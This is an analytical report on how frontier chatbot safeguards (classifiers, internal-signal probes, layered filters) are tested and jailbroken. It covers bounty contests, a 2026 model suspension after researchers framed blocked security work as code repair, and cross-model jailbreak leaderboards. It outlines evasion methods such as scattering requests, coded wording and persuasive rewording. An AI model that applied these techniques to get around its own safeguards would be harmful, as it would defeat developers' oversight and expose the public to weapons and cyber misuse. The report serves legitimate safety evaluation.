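In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a later version to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, and 339 of them got past the first question. Four people got past all eight, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their techniques a universal jailbreak and another borderline. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

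Anthropic pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep using any weakness they found.

Willison criticised the earlier contest for aiming only at universal jailbreaks, since a technique that gets answers to some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Nine of the 113 reports showed such techniques, which got answers to more than six of the ten questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

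Sharma and colleagues answer this kind of worry with a simple model. Suppose building a weapon takes N steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each. The chance of getting one for every step is 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. But this assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no other source of help. Someone who lacks only one or two pieces of information is much more likely to get them all, and Anthropic acknowledges in its safeguards report that its protection is weaker against threats that need little guidance.

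### Whole exchanges and internal signals

Further testing revealed a flaw in checking prompts and answers separately. An attacker could scatter a forbidden request through harmless material for Claude to reassemble, or get Claude to answer in coded language. For example, if the prompt uses "food flavourings" to mean chemical ingredients, an answer using that phrase looks innocent to a classifier that checks only the answer.

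In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads Claude's answer together with the prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it to screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges.

The final version, published in January 2026, replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, a small detector that reads the main model's internal signals. At token t it calculates

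zₜ = W·ψₜ + b,

where ψₜ is the list of internal signals, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. A higher z means that the exchange looks more harmful. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. Claude produces the signals anyway, so reading them costs almost nothing. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

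When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier reads the exchange too. The system then blocks or allows it according to

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both, compared with 10% if they miss the same attacks. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers. The two-stage design gives up some of this benefit, because an attack that keeps the probe's score low enough never reaches the classifier.

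Human testers attacked all four designs. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Added computation (earlier pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
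| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computation, since Anthropic reports that it uses roughly 1% as much as Claude itself. It is much less certain that the probe made the system more robust. If the final system were only as robust as the one before it, testers would still have found at most one serious jailbreak about 48% of the time. There is better evidence that reading whole exchanges helped, since the three designs that do so together had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the earlier rate. But the protected models, questions and rewards also varied, so even this comparison is rough.

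No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. The bounty programme had also found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier version that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

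A jailbreak elaborate enough to get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. On a hard science test, one jailbreak reduced Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. Developers can't count on this effect for long. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the average loss in performance shrank from 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6.

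### Google's detectors for Gemini

Google DeepMind also concluded that it needed more than safety tuning. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write that current methods of training models to reject harmful queries "are not robust enough". They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from requests for help with legitimate security work. Unlike Anthropic's system, these probes read only the prompt.

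Long prompts caused the most trouble. Suppose 50 tokens in a 100,000-token prompt each score 10 for harmfulness and the rest score 0. The average is 0.005, which looks harmless. One of Google's new designs uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, so harmless padding doesn't lower the score.

Google also combined its probes with a language model. The system uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and sends the other cases to the language model. It made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

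The work informed detectors that Google now uses in Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and that doing so may be impossible. Their conclusion is more pessimistic than Anthropic's, though the two teams measured different things. Google mostly measured how accurately its probes sorted prompts about hacking, while Anthropic counted how often people could extract a whole set of answers about weapons.

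### Are filters just more tuning?

A safeguard classifier is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned, partly on known kinds of attack. It should therefore have adversarial inputs too, and the universal jailbreaks show that it does. Probes, which read a model's internal signals, are also trained. Anthropic says these signals are much harder to manipulate than the model's answers, but Bailey and colleagues had already found inputs that produced harmful answers while the signals looked harmless.

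Still, a classifier has an easier job than a chatbot because it only has to produce a score. A developer can therefore train it heavily on attacks without making Claude worse at writing code or explaining a poem. The drawback is more refusals of harmless requests, though the developer can adjust how many by moving the threshold. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers and more training data generally improved robustness.

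The attacker also has less control over Claude's answer than over the prompt. To get past a classifier that checks the answer, the attacker has to make Claude write something that is useful but looks harmless.

Filters apply much the same remedy as tuning to a narrower problem, where it works better. Their success is not evidence that tuning could make the chatbot itself equally robust. If anything, the decision to add filters suggests that tuning is not enough, because it was made by the developers who know these models best.

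### What a second layer changes

With two layers, the chance that an attack succeeds is

P(beats the model) × P(beats the filter, given that it beat the model).

Of the replayed prompts, 14% got past the tuned model and 0.5% got past both the model and the classifiers, so the classifiers let through about one in 28 of the attacks that tuning had missed. Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates would give the wrong combined rate if the same disguise fools both. An adaptive attacker will look for such a disguise, which is why combined defences for image classifiers turned out little stronger than their parts.

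Filters are also quicker to change than the main model. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, the company can often fix a weakness within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, although fundamental flaws may take weeks or months. When it re-released Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it had added a classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure covers only the one known technique.

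Anthropic built an automated system to attack its own biological-weapons classifiers and find new techniques before attackers do. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that in October 2026 Anthropic met its goal of matching or exceeding what all its bounty participants could find together.

Updates can also correct a filter that blocks too much. At launch, Fable 5's filter blocked almost all biology questions, and the system sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier, which reduced these diversions by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Professional work in virology and drug development stayed blocked because it closely resembles weapons work.

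A filter can also reveal that an attack is under way. UK AISI notes that developing its automated attack sets off many flags, even though single messages are hard to stop. A company that looks for patterns across messages could close the attacker's account before the attack is ready. But it can't sensibly ban people for a single flag. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service that handles a billion requests would block 500,000 of them, many from innocent users.

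Anthropic therefore runs further checks after the conversation, when they can't delay an answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Claude assesses each conversation it has just had. On Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. A 1% error rate would annoy many people if every flag blocked an answer, but it is more tolerable when flags only help decide what to investigate. Anthropic says the check has uncovered large-scale misuse that its other methods missed, and has helped it improve its other classifiers.

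Anthropic argued in July 2026 that none of its safeguards is perfect alone but that together they make Fable 5 very difficult to misuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, likewise describes combining model training with blocking and monitoring. The argument that layered safeguards make attacks harder is sound, and the 50 hours that successful challengers needed in 2025 support it. But this protection depends on the layers failing in different ways and on someone acting on the activity that gets flagged.

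The filters also cover only the subjects on the written list, and only where the company has turned them on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an 11-month gap in coverage that Anthropic disclosed in August. On 30 November, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

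## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5 to do security work that its filters normally blocked. Three days after Anthropic released the model, the company and the US government began to disagree about how much this mattered and whether people should keep using the model in the meantime.

### From release to shutdown

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It restricted Mythos 5 because the underlying model was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers to keep the public from using these abilities in Fable 5. When the classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus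 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks of its filters was probably impossible. It aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. A bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

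On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials about its researchers' findings. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* summarises this account.

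The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model and made no exception for Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and has advised the US government on export controls, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request to give her opinion. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and added new code with deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems. The researchers then asked it to fix the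 code and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The two requests involve much of the same work, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use the same process to look for weaknesses in other people's software.

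### How serious was it?

Officials were worried about Mythos. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they reasoned that if American researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique, but it was unclear what evidence there was for this.

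A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem "as isolated" when it should have fixed it or paused access. The source was objecting to Anthropic treating the attack as a fluke. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic did call the jailbreak narrow, but its argument was about consequences and not about how often the technique worked. It said that the flaws it had seen demonstrated were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

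Anthropic later tested this. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found in the report. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic explained the failure in terms of what it calls a safety margin, the many probably harmless requests that its classifiers deliberately block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic considered the Amazon technique a minor jailbreak, meaning one that gets an answer to a request inside the margin, rather than a more serious one that unlocks dangerous abilities.

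These tests are good evidence that the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have produced. A test whose flaws are easy enough for Haiku or Kimi to find can't show whether Fable 5 would also have found much harder ones when asked in the same way. Anthropic wrote at launch that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic hacking tasks, but that was before it knew of this technique. The officials' worry was therefore reasonable, but it is unclear whether they had evidence for it, since Anthropic says their letter gave no specifics.

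Most of the outside experts who commented sided with Anthropic. Moussouris argued that finding, fixing and testing is what defenders do every day, and that the behaviour in the report was "not a guardrail bypass". Willison (2026) agreed that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but said the models were "not uniquely good" at it.

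The signatories know well how defenders use these models, but their opinion on the incident itself counts for less, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not yet read the report and she had seen it through Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, who favours closer scrutiny of AI, objected mainly to the process. He said there might be good reasons to restrict exports of advanced models, but such decisions needed clear rules and consistent standards.

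Anthropic also objected more broadly that if a single narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, the leading developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. This is a strong argument against demanding a model that nobody can jailbreak. But according to Sacks, the administration had demanded only a fix for one known problem, which is much easier.

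### The fix

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, made up of over 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, collaborate on future releases and tell the government about malicious activity.

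By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In a very small fraction of cases, Fable 5 may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

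This supports only the weakest version of the tuning claim, that a developer can stop a known exploit, and Anthropic describes training a filter, not Fable 5 itself. The government's researchers may have tried new wordings of the same trick, presenting restricted security work as repair, but the 99% figure doesn't cover those wordings.

The fix diverts requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's tests had found could identify the same flaws, so a user whose request is diverted may well receive much the same answer. The fix therefore makes little difference to what the Amazon researchers demonstrated. It matters if the technique could have unlocked more on harder code, as the officials feared.

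### What the fix cost

Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Her first claim was too strong if it meant that Anthropic couldn't block the technique, but her second was right. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it didn't say how much more often. Moussouris replied in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that such work is what defenders do every day.

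Some cost of this kind is hard to avoid. In a later post, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories:

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block it |
| High-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other public models can't easily find | Block it |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
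| Benign | Debugging, or fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow it |

A request to fix code could belong in any of the last three rows, depending on what is wrong with the code. That may become clear only after the model has read it.

The classifiers also have no information about who sent a request. If an attacker and a hospital's IT department send exactly the same text, a filter that uses only the text will block both at the same rate. If it blocks the attacker 99% of the time, it also blocks the hospital 99% of the time. More training can't change this, because the two requests are identical.

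Separating them takes information from outside the conversation. Anthropic gets some by vetting the organisations that may use Mythos 5. It says it expects to block high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to restrict access to people it knows are legitimate. It also keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days so that it can look for patterns across many requests. Vetting only helps the organisations that pass, and Moussouris expects that most of those who need AI's help will never qualify for Mythos.

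### Scoring a jailbreak

The June dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no agreed way of describing how bad a jailbreak was. On 30 June, Anthropic said that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models.
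- Breadth is the number of different targets and offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort someone who already has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Anthropic has since published an early draft of a full severity scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score each finding on the four criteria, and the total sets a minimum level, which they may raise. A finding with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

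Suppose a professional tester spends four months developing a way to make a model attack business software, then tells only the developer about it. The method works on many programs and many kinds of flaw, including flaws that no other public model can find, and the model writes a working attack on the first or second try.

| Criterion | The hypothetical jailbreak | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Greatly speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences if misused | 4, the maximum |
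| Breadth | Works on many programs and kinds of flaw | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs one or two tries and little skill | High |
| Discoverability | Took months of specialist work and remains confidential | 0 |

If somebody posts the technique online, discoverability rises from zero to its maximum, although the model behaves as before. If free models can find and exploit the same flaws two years later, the capability gain drops to zero and the jailbreak becomes CJS-0, however well it still works. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

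A technique that needs many retries scores low on ease of weaponization, but that has no effect on its score for capability gain.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique had a capability gain of zero, and the jailbreak that took Fable 5 off the market was CJS-0. An official could fairly reply that the draft assumes Anthropic's side is right. The draft scores what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, so the score depends on how hard somebody has tried to find out what the jailbreak can do, and a score based on easy flaws could be much too low.

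Measuring against existing tools can also understate what attackers gain from a technique that unlocks every leading model at once. Reviewers scoring any one model would count the others as existing tools, so the gain from that model might look small even if attackers had gained a great deal overall. This is a sensible way to decide whether to recall one company's product, but a government also has to consider the total gain to attackers.

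Reviewers can raise the level for a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental ability and will take a long time to patch. Anthropic thus allows that some jailbreaks may have no quick fix.

### Later bypasses and the November pause

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic invited security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports. It also said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

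On 5 December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a security researcher's complaint about the response. In July, the researcher and collaborators from the CERT division of the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, had described several ways round the protections of Anthropic's chatbots. The researcher says that a jailbreak still works and that Anthropic doesn't answer emails about it. This is only the researcher's account, and its importance depends on what the jailbreak unlocks. If it is accurate, Anthropic has left a known exploit open for about five months, which falls short of even the weakest version of the tuning claim.

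Anthropic has become more cautious about its filters. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of someone misusing an AI system for a cyberattack depends on which safeguards its developers build and how they test them. He also announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

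Amodei was writing about models more capable than the ones Anthropic had already released, so the pause doesn't mean that Anthropic was wrong about the Amazon technique. But the pause shows how quickly a filter can become inadequate without getting any worse. If a new model can do ten times as much damage when somebody gets past the filter, the filter has to let through a tenth as many attacks to keep the expected harm the same.

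## The same jailbreaks tried on several developers' models

During the June dispute, Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry has weaknesses like the one the Amazon researchers found. Even if that is true, these weaknesses are much harder to find in some companies' models than in others. The best evidence for this comes from trying the same jailbreaks on several developers' models, which also shows whether a failure is unique to one of them.

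### Sixty-seven techniques and four models

For its *AI Security Leaderboard* of July 2026, FAR.AI, the organisation behind the later KataGo attacks, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of them can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by hiding it in a document that the model has to complete. The others strengthen or disguise the request, or follow it up with another message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced attacker put together by hand.

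The team tested the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. All four companies have since released newer models. The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half of the requests stated a harmful aim openly, and half asked for technical details that have little legitimate use. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than half. The team called a jailbreak universal if it eventually worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

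| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal for Grok 4.5, although the expert had not tailored them to any model. The expert's attacks worked best in nearly the same domains as the random ones, so experience seems to have helped the expert mainly to exploit the same weak points more effectively.

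Hundreds of combinations worked on most of the requests in a domain on two companies' products, so these failures are not flukes in the sense of being rare or peculiar to one model. But the same attacks never produced a universal jailbreak for the other two companies' models, or for the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Developers can evidently stop this set of attacks from working reliably, even if chatbots in general are vulnerable.

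AI graders decided which attacks had succeeded. Compared with human judgements of 600 responses, the graders counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the true numbers of jailbreaks are probably higher. The zeros for the strongest models look more reliable, because people who read 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 found no successful attacks.

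### Where the $14,000 comes from

The $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That calculation is impossible for a model with no jailbreaks, so the researchers estimated a lower bound instead. Their method is roughly

cost ≈ price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried before one works.

The estimate assumes an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise continues to 103 requests, which is enough to be reasonably sure that the candidate meets the 75% standard. The estimate is higher when the successful candidates are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten different tricks.

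If no candidate works, the last factor in the formula is unknown, but statistics can limit it. Suppose a share r of all possible candidates are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random candidates all fail is then

(1 − r)^1000,

which drops to 5% when r is about 3 in 1,000. After 1,000 failures, the researchers can therefore be 95% confident that r is no higher than that, and that an attacker would have to try at least 333 candidates on average. They put the cost of such a search at about $14,200.

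This is a lower bound on an average, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 candidates worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100. The bound also depends on how many candidates the researchers tested. If they had tried 10,000 without success, the bound would have been about ten times higher, even though the models would have been no more secure.

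FAR.AI gives the same bound of $14,200 for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which it found no universal jailbreak, including biology on Grok 4.5 and on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The bound is also the same for an attacker who skips the eight-request screening, even though skipping it should make a fruitless search much more expensive. The researchers therefore seem to have applied one common ceiling, so readers can't tell from the figure whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether Fable 5's biology safeguards are better than Grok's.

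The dollar figures for the weaker models are also uncertain. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. But the fuller estimate, which accounts for near-copies and for checking that a jailbreak is reliable, puts cyber at $206, the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The ranking of the models is much more certain, because Grok was the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, under every set of assumptions the researchers tried.

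Cost puts very different companies on a common scale, but a company that doubled its price per query would double its measured robustness. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and it leaves out both the risk of losing an account and what a successful attacker gains. Finding a jailbreak could still be worth $14,000 to a well-funded group if it unlocked something dangerous enough. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a grading scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that would count the attacker's gain, much as Anthropic's draft severity scale does.

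### Patched prompts and surviving techniques

FAR.AI's researchers mostly rewrote published jailbreaks because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts that circulate widely. In their experience, the underlying mechanism still works when an attacker builds a new prompt around it. They did not measure how much the rewriting helped, but their results for Grok and Gemini fit this explanation.

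In biology, SpaceXAI did more than patch individual prompts. Of the expert's 500 combinations, ten were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5. Ten was a small number to begin with, but removing all of them shows that the company could improve its safeguards where it concentrated on doing so. In the other four domains, including chemistry and explosives, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more. Random search also found more in total on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

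DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had apparently not patched even a well-known jailbreak prompt. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request made directly. The researchers then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on every request without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

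The jailbreak still worked every time after DeepSeek trained a new model. It should have become less reliable if the original failure had been an accident of one version's training, so at least two generations of DeepSeek models have the weakness. This is weak evidence about the limits of tuning, because there is no sign that DeepSeek had tried to train the weakness away. DeepSeek can't recall the copies of V4-Pro that people have already downloaded, though it can fix a later model.

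FAR.AI concludes in its launch statement that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology", because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against. This conclusion is fair for the attacks in the study but too broad for security in general, because FAR.AI left out every attack that adapts to its target. Adaptive attacks would have been too expensive to run at this scale, and FAR.AI acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore show strong resistance to static attacks, but adaptive attacks have broken many defences with equally good records.

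### How long experts need

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the Institute's experts, who adjust their attacks to each model, had by then found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. How long this took varied enormously, as that report and a talk by a member of the team, Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describe:

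| What the Institute compared | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the Institute doesn't name them. The time rose roughly fortyfold, from ten minutes to seven hours, but the experts broke the older model with an attack that was already public and had to invent one for the newer model. If they had published the new attack, the next person might have needed only minutes. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and points out that the attackers keep improving too, which makes it hard to compare times from different years.

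The Institute attributes the stronger safeguards mainly to the effort and money companies put into them. It also checked whether more capable models are more robust because they better understand when someone is trying to trick them. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a hard science test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in its robustness (R² = 0.097). Greater ability can even help an attacker, because a model may understand a rare language or a code that the weaker model monitoring it can't read.

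Jailbreaking one model took about thirty times as long for biological misuse as for other requests, which supports this view. The model's general ability was the same, so the difference must come from its developer's protections for biology or from the subject itself. The Institute thinks both matter. Some companies have built monitors specifically for biology, and dangerous biology requests have fewer innocent uses than many others, so companies can block them while annoying fewer customers. Equal effort might therefore achieve less in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same help.

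### Results from late 2026

Models still differ widely in how often jailbreaks succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The rates were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later. In a public contest that month, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

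These figures are averages over attempts, so comparing them with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks can't show whether Google has caught up. They do show that some attacks still work on the newest models. In Gray Swan's test, both models were also slightly less secure on biology than on chemistry, unlike in FAR.AI's study.

A newer model isn't always safer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested three Anthropic models with two kinds of attack, an adaptive search and a single rewording of each request to make it more persuasive. Together, the attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% on its successor Fable 5, and 8.19% on the later Fable 5.1. The success rate of persuasive rewording alone rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. A newer language model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the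 increase. Still, the result is a reason to test each release, even when its developer has invested heavily in safeguards.

### Tuning or filters?

All these tests measure complete products, so it is hard to credit tuning with the good results. The two developers with no universal jailbreaks in July had each spent about a year or more improving layered safeguards. FAR.AI did record how often a filter in each service blocked a plain harmful request before the model wrote anything. The table averages these rates across FAR.AI's two sets of requests and, where the study found a universal jailbreak, gives the fuller cost estimate in dollars.

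| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Chemical | 39% ($102) | 1% ($307) | 1% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% ($136) | 0% ($393) | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% ($164) | 0% ($316) | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% ($206) | 0% ($581) | 88% | 100% |

Gemini and Grok resisted the attacks only in biology, the one domain where their services blocked most plain requests. This suggests that much of the resistance came from filters, since both models also refused nearly all the plain requests in the other domains but still failed there under attack. Gemini, for example, answered only one of the 360 plain requests, even with ten tries at each.

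The graders may have missed some universal jailbreaks for biology, though. In the human check, they missed a third of the successful biology attacks. If they missed a third of a jailbreak's successes, even one that worked on every biology request would have scored only about 67%, below the 75% standard. This can't have happened to every jailbreak, because the same graders passed ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3.

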